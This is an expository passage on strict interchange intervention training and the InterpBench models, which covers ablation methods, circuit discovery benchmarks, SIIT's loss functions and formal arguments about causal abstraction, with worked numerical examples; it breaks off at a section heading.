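# Strict interchange intervention training and the ground truth of planted circuits

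## Circuits, interventions and models built to contain a known circuit

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) is a method of training a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to carry out a chosen algorithm in chosen parts of the network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with a collection of 86 transformers trained this way. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to use a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to work out which algorithm it runs. Researchers in the field have written several programs that search a network for the parts responsible for a task. Testing such a program requires a network in which those parts are already known, and nobody knows them for networks trained in the ordinary way. SIIT is an attempt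 to produce networks suitable for these tests.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer adds to. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks "read" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "write" by adding their result to it. A final linear map turns the stream into the output scores, or logits.

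Each layer writes to the residual stream by adding to it, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. A head in layer 1 therefore feeds layer 7 directly, whatever the layers in between do. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of such a link as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. If this product is close to zero, the later layer reads almost nothing of what the earlier one wrote. This can easily happen because the stream has many dimensions and different layers can use different ones.

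This gives a graph whose nodes are the components, each an attention head or an MLP block, and whose edges are the connections, each the path by which one component's output enters a later component's input through the residual stream. The units can also be finer, such as single neurons or the separate query, key and value inputs of a head. Connections soon outnumber components. A model with two layers of four heads and one MLP block each has 10 components but 54 connections, counting those that start at the embedding or end at the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with about 32,000 connections for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019.

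A circuit is the part of this graph that carries out a given task. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal barely changes the result. "Removal" needs a careful definition here.

### Three ways to take a component out

Deleting a component from the sum replaces its output with zeros, and zero is a value like any other. So every test of this sort replaces an activation with some value, and the choice of value determines what the test measures.

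A toy model computes 3x + 2 on the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5. Component A writes 3x. Component B writes 1 regardless of the input. Component C writes −1 for odd inputs and +1 for even ones. The output step adds A's value, B's value and the absolute value of C's, which is always 1. For the input 1, the output is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

An interchange intervention, also called resample ablation, runs the model on one input (the base) while a component's activation takes the value it has on another input (the source). Mean ablation replaces the activation by its average over a dataset, and zero ablation replaces it by zeros. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the three interventions give:

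| Component | Writes on base | Writes on source | Average | Output after interchange | Output after mean ablation | Output after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The interchange tests whether the output depends on how this component's activation differs between the two inputs. Only A passes. A single pair can mislead, so in practice researchers average over many pairs. Mean ablation tests whether the model can do without everything that varies in the component's output, while keeping the constant part. It usually gives the same result as the interchange, but it gives a different result for C. The average of −1 and +1 is 0, a value that C never writes and that the output step can't handle sensibly. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the component to write anything at all, so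 B matters too, although it carries no information about the input.

Researchers disagree about which intervention to prefer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used mean ablation because they found zero ablation noisy and suggested that later components may rely on the average activation as a built-in constant. Conmy and colleagues prefer interchanges, citing an argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Judging by the toy model, B and C seem to be the cases to watch, since a component can appear to have no effect under one intervention and some effect under another, even in a correctly run experiment.

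Researchers can also intervene on a single connection, changing what one later component receives from an earlier one while leaving the original value in place for all the others. Wang and colleagues call their version of this path patching, and ACDC tests connections in a similar way. Swapping a component's whole output changes what every later component receives from it, so the experiment can show that a head matters without showing which later components it matters to.

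### High-level models and alignments

Researchers can find the important components without knowing what they compute. They state a hypothesis about the computation by writing the supposed algorithm as a small causal graph of variables, called the high-level model. The transformer is the low-level model. An alignment maps each high-level variable to the component or components supposed to compute it. Those components are called aligned, and the rest are off-circuit.

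*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the sum a + b + c as an example. One high-level model first computes s = a + b and then adds c. Another adds all three numbers in one step, and a third could start with b + c. All of them give the right answer on every input, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

Interchange interventions can test whether a component computes a particular variable. Suppose a transformer adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis is that a certain head computes s = a + b. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (10, 20, 30). In the high-level model, replacing s with its source value gives 30 + 3 = 33. If the same swap on the head also makes the transformer output 33, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. If the head computes b + c instead, the output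 will be 1 + 50 = 51. A high-level model describes the transformer well to the extent that their outputs agree after such swaps, over many pairs of inputs and for every variable in the alignment.

However, the agreement covers only the variables in the high-level model. Off-circuit components correspond to none of these variables, so this test does not intervene on them.

### Why circuits found by hand make weak references

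An obvious way to grade a circuit discovery algorithm is to run it on a model that people have already analysed and compare the circuit it finds with theirs. The best-known candidate is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Their circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

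Wang and colleagues worked carefully, and the evidence against treating their circuit as the truth comes largely from their own paper. They measure performance by the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one, which averages 3.56 in the full model. When they mean-ablate every attention head outside the circuit, without intervening on the MLP blocks, the circuit comes within 0.46 of that average, or 87% of the full performance. A cruder circuit, which leaves out several of the classes of heads they had identified, comes within 0.1. Matching the model's performance is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

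Redundancy causes much of the difficulty. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and then used a stricter test to look for other missing components. Write M for the model, C for the circuit and F for the average logit difference. For any set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score is |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, the gap between circuit and model after K is removed from both. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the gap should be small for every K. It was small for randomly chosen sets, but a greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. Most of those sets had no evident interpretation, and trying every possible K would take far too long.

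Conmy and colleagues used this circuit and several others as the answer key for ACDC, labelling each connection as inside or outside the circuit. The IOI key alone has 1,041 connections. They acknowledge that the keys probably include superfluous connections and miss important ones, and that their "ground truth" is therefore not fully reliable. When an algorithm returns a connection that the key lacks, nobody can tell whether the algorithm or the key is wrong.

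The comparison is also somewhat circular, because ACDC automates the patching experiments that people use to find circuits. Agreement between ACDC and hand analysis may partly reflect their shared method and its blind spots. More careful hand analysis would help, but it's hard to see how it could guarantee that nothing is missing.

### Compiling the circuit in

The alternative is to start from the algorithm and build the network around it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this. It takes a program written in RASP, a small language designed by Gail Weiss and colleagues whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns elementwise operations, which transform the value at each position, into MLP blocks. It turns select-aggregate operations, which select a set of positions for each position and average the values there,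 into attention heads.

The running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program marks each position that holds an "x" with a 1 and every other position with a 0. Then, for each position, it selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr traces such a program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates every operation into a hand-designed block, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives each variable its own orthogonal set of dimensions in the residual stream. In the compiled model, one MLP block writes the marks, one attention head averages them, and the remaining attention layer and MLP block do nothing.

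So the circuit has two components, and we can read off its connections too. The MLP block uses the token identities from the embedding, the head uses the positions from the embedding and the marks from the MLP block, and the output uses the result from the head. In a compiled model the connections are as certain as the components, because each variable has its own dimensions and a component that doesn't use a variable has zero weights on it.

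Compiled transformers, however, look very little like trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that these models show no superposition, the overlapping storage that seems to let trained networks fit more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions. Compiled models are also often deeper and wider than the task requires, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes partly to Tracr's rules for assigning blocks to layers.

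This also seems to affect the grading of discovery methods. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two compiled models. It did poorly when activations were replaced with those from other inputs, but recovered the circuit perfectly at any positive threshold when they were replaced with zeros. This is probably because zero represents "off" in a compiled model. A method tuned on such models could come to depend on that and fail on a network where it isn't true. Lindner and colleagues themselves recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

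They also tried to make the models more realistic by inserting a learned projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all other weights and trained the projection by gradient descent to reproduce the compiled model's final output and the output of every layer. For the "x" program, 6 dimensions did as well as the original 14. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed model reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled model. The compiled model stored each number's target position as a one-hot code, with one dimension per possible position. The compressed model apparently stored it as a single quantity, so even this limited training had moved the model away from its documented design.

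### Training the circuit in

SIIT goes further and trains all the weights. It keeps the compiled model only as the high-level model, fixes an alignment in advance, and trains a new transformer to respond to interchange interventions as the high-level model does. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced this method, interchange intervention training, in 2022. The strict version adds a penalty whenever swapping an off-circuit component changes the output. Of the 86 InterpBench models, 85 are built from RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. For the RASP models, Gupta and colleagues raised the number of heads per layer to as many as four, where Tracr usually produces one or two, so that some heads would have no role. They then assigned each compiled head to a randomly selected head in the same layer of the new model. The hope is that the new model's weights will look like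 those of any other trained network, while its circuit is known as well as a Tracr model's.

It is not obvious that the key is as good, because it no longer holds by construction. Gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so every component in a trained model picks up at least a trace of everything written before it, and whether a given connection "exists" has to be judged by its effects. The training also swaps only the outputs of whole components, not individual connections. InterpBench nonetheless lists the connections in each model's true circuit, and Gupta and colleagues use these lists to score discovery algorithms connection by connection. We therefore need to check whether a model trained in this way contains only the mechanism that its makers planted, and whether the training determines its connections as firmly as its components.

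## How strict interchange intervention training works

SIIT trains a transformer on three losses: the interchange loss of ordinary interchange intervention training (IIT), a loss for getting the task right, and the penalty on off-circuit components. Each loss compares the transformer's output with a target, using cross-entropy for tasks that choose a category and mean squared error for tasks that produce a number. The losses differ in which activation the training swaps and where the target comes from.

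### The interchange loss

Geiger, Wu and colleagues originally intended IIT to build existing knowledge about a problem's structure into networks that otherwise learn from data. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022; preprint 2021), they tested it on handwritten digits, navigation commands and logical relations between sentences, and it did better than multi-task training and data augmentation on all three.

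Some notation helps here. Write I(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M on the base input b when V takes the value it has on the source input s. Let H be the high-level model, T the transformer, V a high-level variable and Π(V) the component or components aligned with it. Then, summing over pairs of inputs b and s:

IIT loss = Σ Loss( I(H, b, s, V), I(T, b, s, Π(V)) )

Training makes the same swap in both models and penalises any difference between their outputs. The high-level model supplies the target output, so nobody has to label the results of the swaps.

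The transformer's output after a swap depends on its runs on both the base and the source, so backpropagation sends gradients through both. Gradients through the source run train the aligned components and everything before them to write the right values, and gradients through the base run train the later components to use those values.

A small example from Geiger and colleagues shows that a network can answer every input correctly and still disagree with the high-level model after an interchange intervention. A network with two hidden units computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The units compute h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for x₁, aligned with h₁, and one for x₂, aligned with h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the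 source, swapping the variable for x₁ gives the high-level model the values 1 and 1, so it outputs "true". The same swap gives the network h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.5 from the base, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false".

Two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs give 32 possible swaps of aligned components, and the network disagrees with the high-level model on 6 of them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two agree, so it is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. A single training update on one failing swap raised IIA to 100%. The loss stayed above zero because it depends on the exact scores, whereas IIA depends only on the answer those scores lead to.

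### The behaviour loss and the strictness loss

The second loss involves no swap. Writing y_b for the correct output on b:

Behaviour loss = Σ Loss( y_b, T(b) )

This is the ordinary supervised training loss. Gupta and colleagues include it, as Geiger and colleagues proposed, so that the transformer does not overfit to the swaps and perform poorly on the task itself.

Both of these losses can be zero while an off-circuit component still affects the output, because IIT never intervenes on off-circuit components. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, with 3x as the only high-level variable. The aligned component A writes 3x, the off-circuit components B and C write x and −x, and the output step sums all three and adds 2. On the base input 1, the output is correct, 3 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 5. Swapping in A's value from the source input 4 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, which matches the high-level model.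 Both losses are zero, but swapping B alone gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, so B affects the output. Gupta and colleagues motivate their method with a similar three-component example.

The strictness loss penalises such effects. With U for an off-circuit component:

Strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b, I(T, b, s, U) )

In the example, this loss compares 8 with 5. The target is the correct output on the base input, so the high-level model is used only to supply that answer. The corresponding metric is strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), the share of swaps of off-circuit components that leave the output unchanged.

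An off-circuit component may still add a constant to the output, because interchanging a constant has no effect. Gupta and colleagues point out that the component only has to behave like a constant on inputs from the task. The loss does not constrain its behavior on other inputs.

In his account of the project, Gupta mentions more direct ways to keep components out of a circuit, such as blocking gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights of off-circuit components. None worked as well as the penalty. He guesses that this was because the residual streams were very small and the models started from random weights, so the off-circuit components kept adding noise to the dimensions that the circuit needed. This seems plausible, because a frozen head with random weights still writes something that varies with the input, and a narrow stream leaves the circuit little room to avoid it.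 The penalty drastically shrank what some off-circuit components write.

### One round of training

Gupta and colleagues' Algorithm 1 combines the losses as follows.

1. Draw a base input and a source input, along with the correct output for the base. In practice the program does this for a batch of 512 pairs.
2. Pick a high-level variable at random and swap it in the high-level model. Swap the aligned components in the transformer, compute the IIT loss and update the transformer's weights.
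3. Pick one off-circuit component at random and swap it in the transformer. Compute the strictness loss, multiply it by a strictness weight and update the weights again.
4. Run the transformer on the base input without a swap, compute the behaviour loss and update the weights once more.

In the Tracr example that computes running fractions of "x", suppose the base is the earlier input, x, a, c, x, and the source is a, x, x, c. The correct output on the base is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If step 2 swaps the MLP block that marks each "x", the target becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, because the head now averages the marks from the source. If step 3 swaps an off-circuit head, the target remains 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Step 4 has the same target but swaps no components.

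Step 3 uses the single-node version of the strictness loss, which swaps at most one off-circuit component at a time.

### Settings and sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues ran their published experiments on 16 models built from RASP programs, plus the indirect-object model. They trained the 16 with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. The IIT and behaviour losses each had a weight of 1. The strictness weight varied by task: 0.4 for nine models, 0.5 for one, 1 for five, and 10 for the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. Each training set held between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs, and the compiled Tracr model supplied the correct outputs. Training usually took 1 to 8 hours on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

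The alignment assigns compiled heads at random within each layer, so a head's index does not show whether it belongs to the circuit. Each compiled MLP block is aligned with the MLP block in the same layer of the new model. Gupta and colleagues made the heads half as wide as those in the compiled models and set the width of the residual stream to the head width times the number of heads, which is why the streams are so narrow.

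Training stopped when IIA and SIIA both reached 100% on a validation set a fifth the size of the training set. This criterion is stricter when the program tests each component more thoroughly. According to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, the original code computed IIA for only one component per validation batch. The smallest validation sets held about 4,000 inputs, or eight batches if validation batches were as large as training batches, so a component in a larger circuit may have been tested only once or twice. Anders changed the code to test every aligned component and average the results.

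Gupta and colleagues tried a range of strictness weights on four randomly chosen tasks, with at most 10 passes through the data (epochs). A weight of 0.5, half that of the other two losses, gave the best results on average. Lower weights reduced SIIA and higher ones reduced IIA, a trade-off one would expect if the corresponding losses compete for the same parameters. Scores fell by up to 20% at weights below 0.5 and by up to 10% at weights above it.

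Results also vary between runs. Gupta and colleagues trained seven tasks for 20 epochs with ten random seeds each, and some tasks had not reached 100% on every score by the end. Averaged over the tasks, they report standard deviations of about 8 percentage points for SIIA, 9 for IIA and 7 for accuracy. The caption of the accompanying plot gives much smaller spreads, 0–1 points for some tasks and 4–5 for others, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The larger figures may also include variation between strictness weights. Either way, some tasks train reliably while others depend a good deal on the random seed, and the 16 models are by definition runs that succeeded.

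### One summed loss and larger swaps

Anders and Garriga-Alonso revised the procedure in the summer of 2024. They disliked making three separate updates per batch, because each one moves the weights towards the minimum of a different loss. Gupta and colleagues had found that adding up the three losses and making one update worked worse, and Anders saw the same with Adam's default settings.

Anders suspected that Adam's long memory was keeping training on the summed loss from converging. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each step. Two coefficients, called betas, control how slowly older gradients fade from these averages. With the default second beta of 0.999, the average of the squares covers roughly the last thousand updates, compared with the last ten at 0.9. Anders reasoned that separate updates might have helped by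 leaving a gap between steps on the same loss, and that a shorter memory might have a similar effect. He cut the second beta to 0.9, left the first at its default of 0.9, and found that training on the summed loss now converged. His explanation is speculative, but Gupta and colleagues later adopted the change and credit the summed loss with making training more stable.

The other major change is to the strictness loss. If training swaps only one off-circuit component at a time, the others remain intact and could learn to compensate for it, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The subset version therefore selects each off-circuit component independently with probability 0.5 and swaps all the selected ones together. With two off-circuit heads, a quarter of the draws swap both, half swap exactly one, and a quarter swap neither. When neither is swapped, the strictness loss is identical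 to the behaviour loss. However many components there are, training swaps any given pair together in a quarter of the draws, but it swaps any given set of ten together only about once in a thousand draws.

Anders also changed the loss weights to 0.4 for behaviour, 1 for IIT and 0.4 for strictness. The behaviour and strictness losses share a target but push training in different directions, since the first lets the transformer use every component and the second requires it to work without some of them. He weighted them equally because he saw no reason to favour either. He gave the IIT loss more weight than the other two combined because he considered matching the high-level model the hardest part.

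InterpBench contains models from both versions because Gupta and colleagues added 69 models after evaluating the first 16. They tried various loss weights for the later models and trained them for up to 3,000 epochs.

| | 16 evaluated RASP models | 69 later RASP models |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates per batch | Three, one for each loss | One, for the summed loss |
| Off-circuit components swapped together | One | Each with probability 0.5 |
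| Adam's betas | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 throughout | Falls linearly from 0.001 to 0.0002 |
| Final SIIA | 100% | Just under 100% for most |

More than 50 of the later models have an SIIA below 100%, usually by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A model that counts how often each token occurs has one of the lower values, 99.623%, which means that about one swap in 265 changes the output. These small shortfalls don't make the later models worse than the earlier ones, because the later training was stricter. The earlier models were never trained to withstand swaps of two off-circuit components at once, which matters because nearly all of Gupta and colleagues' published evidence comes from those models.

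### What InterpBench contains

Given a few examples, GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs, including all 16 used for the evaluated models. The other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs by Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer. Two of the evaluated models output numbers, and the rest output categories. Their tasks include detecting spam from keywords, removing consecutive duplicates and repeating the input.

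The tasks vary in quality. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models public in 2024 and concluded that some did not work as intended and others relied purely on memorisation. The five they found most robust were the two that compute fractions, one that classifies tokens by frequency, and two that remove repeated tokens in different ways.

There are also fewer distinct circuits than models. Many of the later programs apply a single function, such as a sine, a cube or a factorial, to each number separately, and Tracr can compile any such function into one MLP block. For *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) needed many different examples to train a neural network to predict the circuits of models it had not seen before. They found that 48 of the models had the same circuit as one of 8 others. Without these 48 and one released model that they call defective,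 35 RASP models remain. They count 84 RASP models and two indirect-object models, where Gupta and colleagues count 85 and one. A likely reason is that the program for removing consecutive duplicates appears among both the 16 evaluated models and the 69 later ones.

To get more examples, Tan and colleagues ran the training procedure themselves on 30 candidate programs from TracrBench. One program did not compile within their time limit. They reloaded the transformers trained for the other 29 from saved weights and checked whether each reproduced its program's behaviour on held-out inputs. Only eight did, so the procedure yielded a usable model for about a quarter of the candidates.

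Tan and colleagues don't say why so many failed. InterpBench already included 59 TracrBench programs, so the remaining ones may have been harder. Tan's group also didn't develop SIIT, and may have spent less time tuning it to each task than its developers did. Still, the result suggests that applying SIIT to a new program takes considerable effort. Gupta likewise said his team took far too long to get it working even on Tracr models.

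The check involves no swaps and tests only what the behaviour loss trains. A transformer that fails cannot have implemented the intended algorithm properly, but a transformer could pass while doing the whole computation in off-circuit components. Tan and colleagues report neither IIA nor SIIA for the 8 models they kept, and they rely on the training procedure to have put the circuit in the right place.

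### Larger circuits and shared components

The method does not require a RASP program. Gupta and colleagues wrote the high-level model for indirect object identification by hand, as a much simplified version of the circuit in GPT-2 small. It has three parts. A duplicate token head outputs the position where a repeated name first occurs, or −1 if no name occurs twice. An S-inhibition head passes the repeated name to a name mover head, which raises the scores of all the other names.

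The transformer has 6 layers of 4 heads each and a residual stream with 64 dimensions. Gupta and colleagues trained it with the single-node version and a strictness weight of 0.4. They applied the IIT and strictness losses only at the last token of the sentence, where the answer belongs, and an ordinary cross-entropy loss at every other token. They gave the losses from swaps ten times as much weight.

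The alignment is coarser than in the RASP models because each high-level node corresponds to an entire layer. Training determines which layer computes each node, but not how that layer's four heads divide the computation. One head might do all of it, or all four might contribute. The model is therefore a good test of whether a discovery method can find the right layers, but a weaker test of whether it can find the right heads.

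Anders and Garriga-Alonso extended the method by training several circuits into one transformer. Real networks use the same parts for many purposes, and individual neurons often respond to unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped to produce this by making circuits for different tasks share MLP blocks while keeping the attention heads separate. Two of the four tasks were to check whether parentheses balance and whether a string contains more opening than closing parentheses, and the other two were to remove repeated tokens in different ways. A token at the start of each input identifies the task, and the alignment reserves an extra head for reading it.

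In a model that performs several tasks, the source and base may belong to different tasks. Swapping the head that reads the task token then makes the high-level model apply the source's task to the base's input, which may contain tokens outside that task's vocabulary. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced these with random tokens from that vocabulary. They considered swapping only between inputs of the same task, but then the head that reads the task token would never receive a different value and could not learn its role.

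The parentheses task showed that the choice of inputs matters too. Nearly all random strings of parentheses are unbalanced, so a transformer can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". Most of these strings have two faults, since the totals differ and somewhere a closing parenthesis lacks a partner. A swap that corrects only one fault leaves the answer unchanged, so the transformer learns nothing about the component involved. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore added strings with only one of the two faults. They ran out of time before testing whether the neurons in the shared MLP blocks had become polysemantic.

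Gupta doubts that the method will scale to much larger models, partly because the number of interventions needed to cover every possibility grows exponentially. In GPT-2 small, 118 attention heads lie outside the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which gives 2¹¹⁸ possible combinations, or more than 10³⁵. Training on random subsets avoids trying every combination, but in a model of that size it would leave almost all of them untested.

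## Formal arguments: what zero training loss guarantees

No training run reaches a loss of exactly zero, but the zero-loss case shows the most that these losses could establish. Geiger and colleagues claim that a network with zero IIT loss stands in a precise relation, called constructive abstraction, to the high-level model. Gupta objects that this relation also covers interventions on off-circuit components, which IIT never makes, and says that SIIT supplies the missing condition. The objection is correct under the definition of constructive abstraction, but the claim about SIIT is only partly true.

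### What the proof shows

The proof takes a few lines. Pick one high-level variable V and let the high-level model compute all the others as usual. The IIT loss is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, one for each pair of inputs, so if the sum is zero then every term is zero. Assume also that a term is zero only when the two models give the same answer. Then, in the notation used above for the losses, for every base b and source s:

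I(H, b, s, V) = κ( I(T, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here κ converts the network's output into one of the high-level model's answers, for example by picking the answer with the highest score. So zero loss over all pairs means every swap of aligned components gives the result the high-level model predicts.

This proof is correct. Geiger and colleagues then state that the equation "is in fact a *constructive* abstraction relationship" as Beckers and Halpern define it, but give no separate argument for that step. The equation covers one high-level variable at a time, compares only final outputs, and omits the off-circuit components.

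### Constructive abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) set out to define when a coarse, high-level causal model faithfully describes a detailed, low-level one. They treat each model as a set of variables with an equation for each variable. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the equations compute the rest. A map τ translates each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model.

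A constructive abstraction divides the low-level variables into one group for each high-level variable, plus a remainder that may be empty. The map τ computes each high-level variable from its own group and ignores the remainder. In a trained transformer, the aligned components form the groups for the high-level variables, and all the off-circuit components form the remainder.

The definition then requires that we reach the same high-level state whether we intervene on the low-level model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the high-level model. A low-level intervention translates into a high-level one if the low-level states it allows translate into exactly the states the high-level one allows. For example, suppose a head stores the sum s = a + b as 2s. Fixing the head at 22 restricts nothing else, so the low-level states it allows translate into all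 the high-level states where s is 11. The intervention therefore translates into fixing s at 11.

When an experimenter fixes an off-circuit component at 7, the states still allowed translate into every possible high-level state, because τ ignores that component. The corresponding high-level intervention therefore fixes nothing, so fixing the component must leave every high-level variable unchanged, including the intermediate ones. If the experimenter also fixes an aligned component, the off-circuit component must still make no difference to the result.

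Beckers and Halpern reason this way in one of their examples. Their low-level model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and their high-level model has its kinetic and potential energy. With only the mass fixed, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any combination of energies, so fixing the mass should change nothing. But doubling the mass at a given velocity and height doubles both energies, so they conclude that the high-level model fails the condition.

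### The objection and two defences

Gupta had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write out the formal version of his objection, which is a good reason to check it. Its central step, the one just described, is correct. Constructive abstraction applies to every intervention that has a high-level counterpart. Interventions on the remainder have one, the intervention that fixes nothing, but the IIT loss doesn't cover them. Zero IIT loss therefore does not imply constructive abstraction.

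One defence is that the claim holds for the interventions that IIT uses, and Gupta grants that the proof makes sense on those terms. Beckers and Halpern define a weaker relation in which the modeller lists the allowed interventions. In their physics example, the energies become a valid abstraction once the list excludes interventions that fix only the mass. A list containing only swaps of aligned components would similarly make Geiger and colleagues' claim hold, but the result would no longer be constructive abstraction, which doesn't let the modeller choose the list. Writing about a still weaker relation, Beckers and Halpern warn that a short list places very few constraints on the high-level model.

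Later theory suggests a better defence. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks constructive abstraction down into marginalisation, variable merging and value merging. In causal modelling, marginalising a variable usually means deleting it and substituting its equation wherever another equation uses it. The outputs stay the same, but nobody can intervene on the deleted variable any more. If we treat off-circuit components this way, it no longer matters how much they compute, as long as swaps of the aligned components produce the right outputs.

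This seems reasonable for someone who wants a network that behaves as if it followed the high-level model, but it is no use for a benchmark. A circuit discovery method works on the actual transformer, which still contains the off-circuit components, and in the benchmark's ground truth those components play no part. If some of them do play a part, a method that correctly reports them will be penalized.

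Geiger's own publications do not give one consistent reading. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which he co-wrote, defines constructive abstraction over every low-level input and intervention, and uses swaps to look for counterexamples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is suitably careful, describing agreement under aligned swaps as evidence for an abstraction. But Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, repeat the original guarantee without restricting the interventions. The omission probably makes little difference to their work, because each of the 13 modules in their main network is aligned with one variable of a diabetes simulator, so none is off-circuit.

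### Components that cancel out

Two constructed examples show what the missing interventions can hide. The first is the 3x + 2 network from the previous section, where A writes 3x and the off-circuit components B and C write x and −x. With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, the possible swaps give:

| Components swapped | Network's output | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
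| C | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 5 |

Swapping B or C alone exposes the fault, but swapping both hides it because their new values cancel just as the old ones did. An experiment that replaces everything outside the circuit at once would therefore miss the fault. Both versions of the strictness loss would detect it, since each swaps B or C alone at least half the time.

The joint swap was bound to succeed here. Swapping B and C on base 1 leaves A at its value for 1 and the other two at their values for 4. Starting from base 4 and swapping in A's value from 1 produces the same state, and zero IIT loss guarantees the right answer for it. The same argument holds for any network in which all the components read only the input, the output step reads only the components, and a single aligned component should determine the answer. In such a network, swapping the whole remainder adds nothing to what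 IIT has tested, so only swaps of part of the remainder can find a new fault. Real transformers don't meet these conditions, because components read from one another and the embedding also reaches the output directly.

### Components that back each other up

In the second example, the intended output is x₁ + x₂. The high-level model has one variable, for x₁, and its output step reads x₂ directly from the input. The network has an aligned component that writes x₁, but its output step gets x₂ from three off-circuit components instead of from the input. Each of the three writes a copy of x₂, and the output step uses whichever value at least two of them share.

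With (1, 2) as the base and (10, 20) as the source, the network correctly outputs 3 when nothing is swapped. Swapping the aligned component gives 10 + 2 = 12, as in the high-level model. Swapping one copy changes the three votes to 20, 2 and 2, so the output is still 3. The behaviour loss, the IIT loss and the single-node strictness loss are therefore all zero. But swapping two copies changes the votes to 20, 20 and 2, so the output becomes 21.

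So a network can satisfy the single-node version while sending half of its computation through off-circuit components. The intended circuit carries x₂ directly from the embedding to the output step, but this network routes it through three components outside the circuit. The subset version would detect this because it swaps each of the three copies of x₂ independently with probability 1/2. Half its draws therefore swap two or more copies and produce the wrong output.

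Anders introduced the subset version because he feared a similar problem. In his scenario, two off-circuit heads do the same job as an aligned head, and a later MLP block discards the result of whichever head differs from the other two. The IIT loss would already penalize this simple form. Swapping the aligned head's result would make it differ from the other two, so the MLP block would discard the new value and the network's output would not change as the high-level model requires. The backup in the second example survives IIT because no aligned component is responsible for x₂. Such backups may be a realistic concern, since many RASP programs have steps that read token identities or positions directly from the embedding.

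Redundancy of this type also needs a nonlinear step, such as the majority vote. If the output were the sum of what the components write, and no single swap changed it at all, then no combination of swaps could change it either. Transformers have nonlinear steps in every MLP block and attention head, so we can't rely on the output being a simple sum.

### Values from the data and arbitrary values

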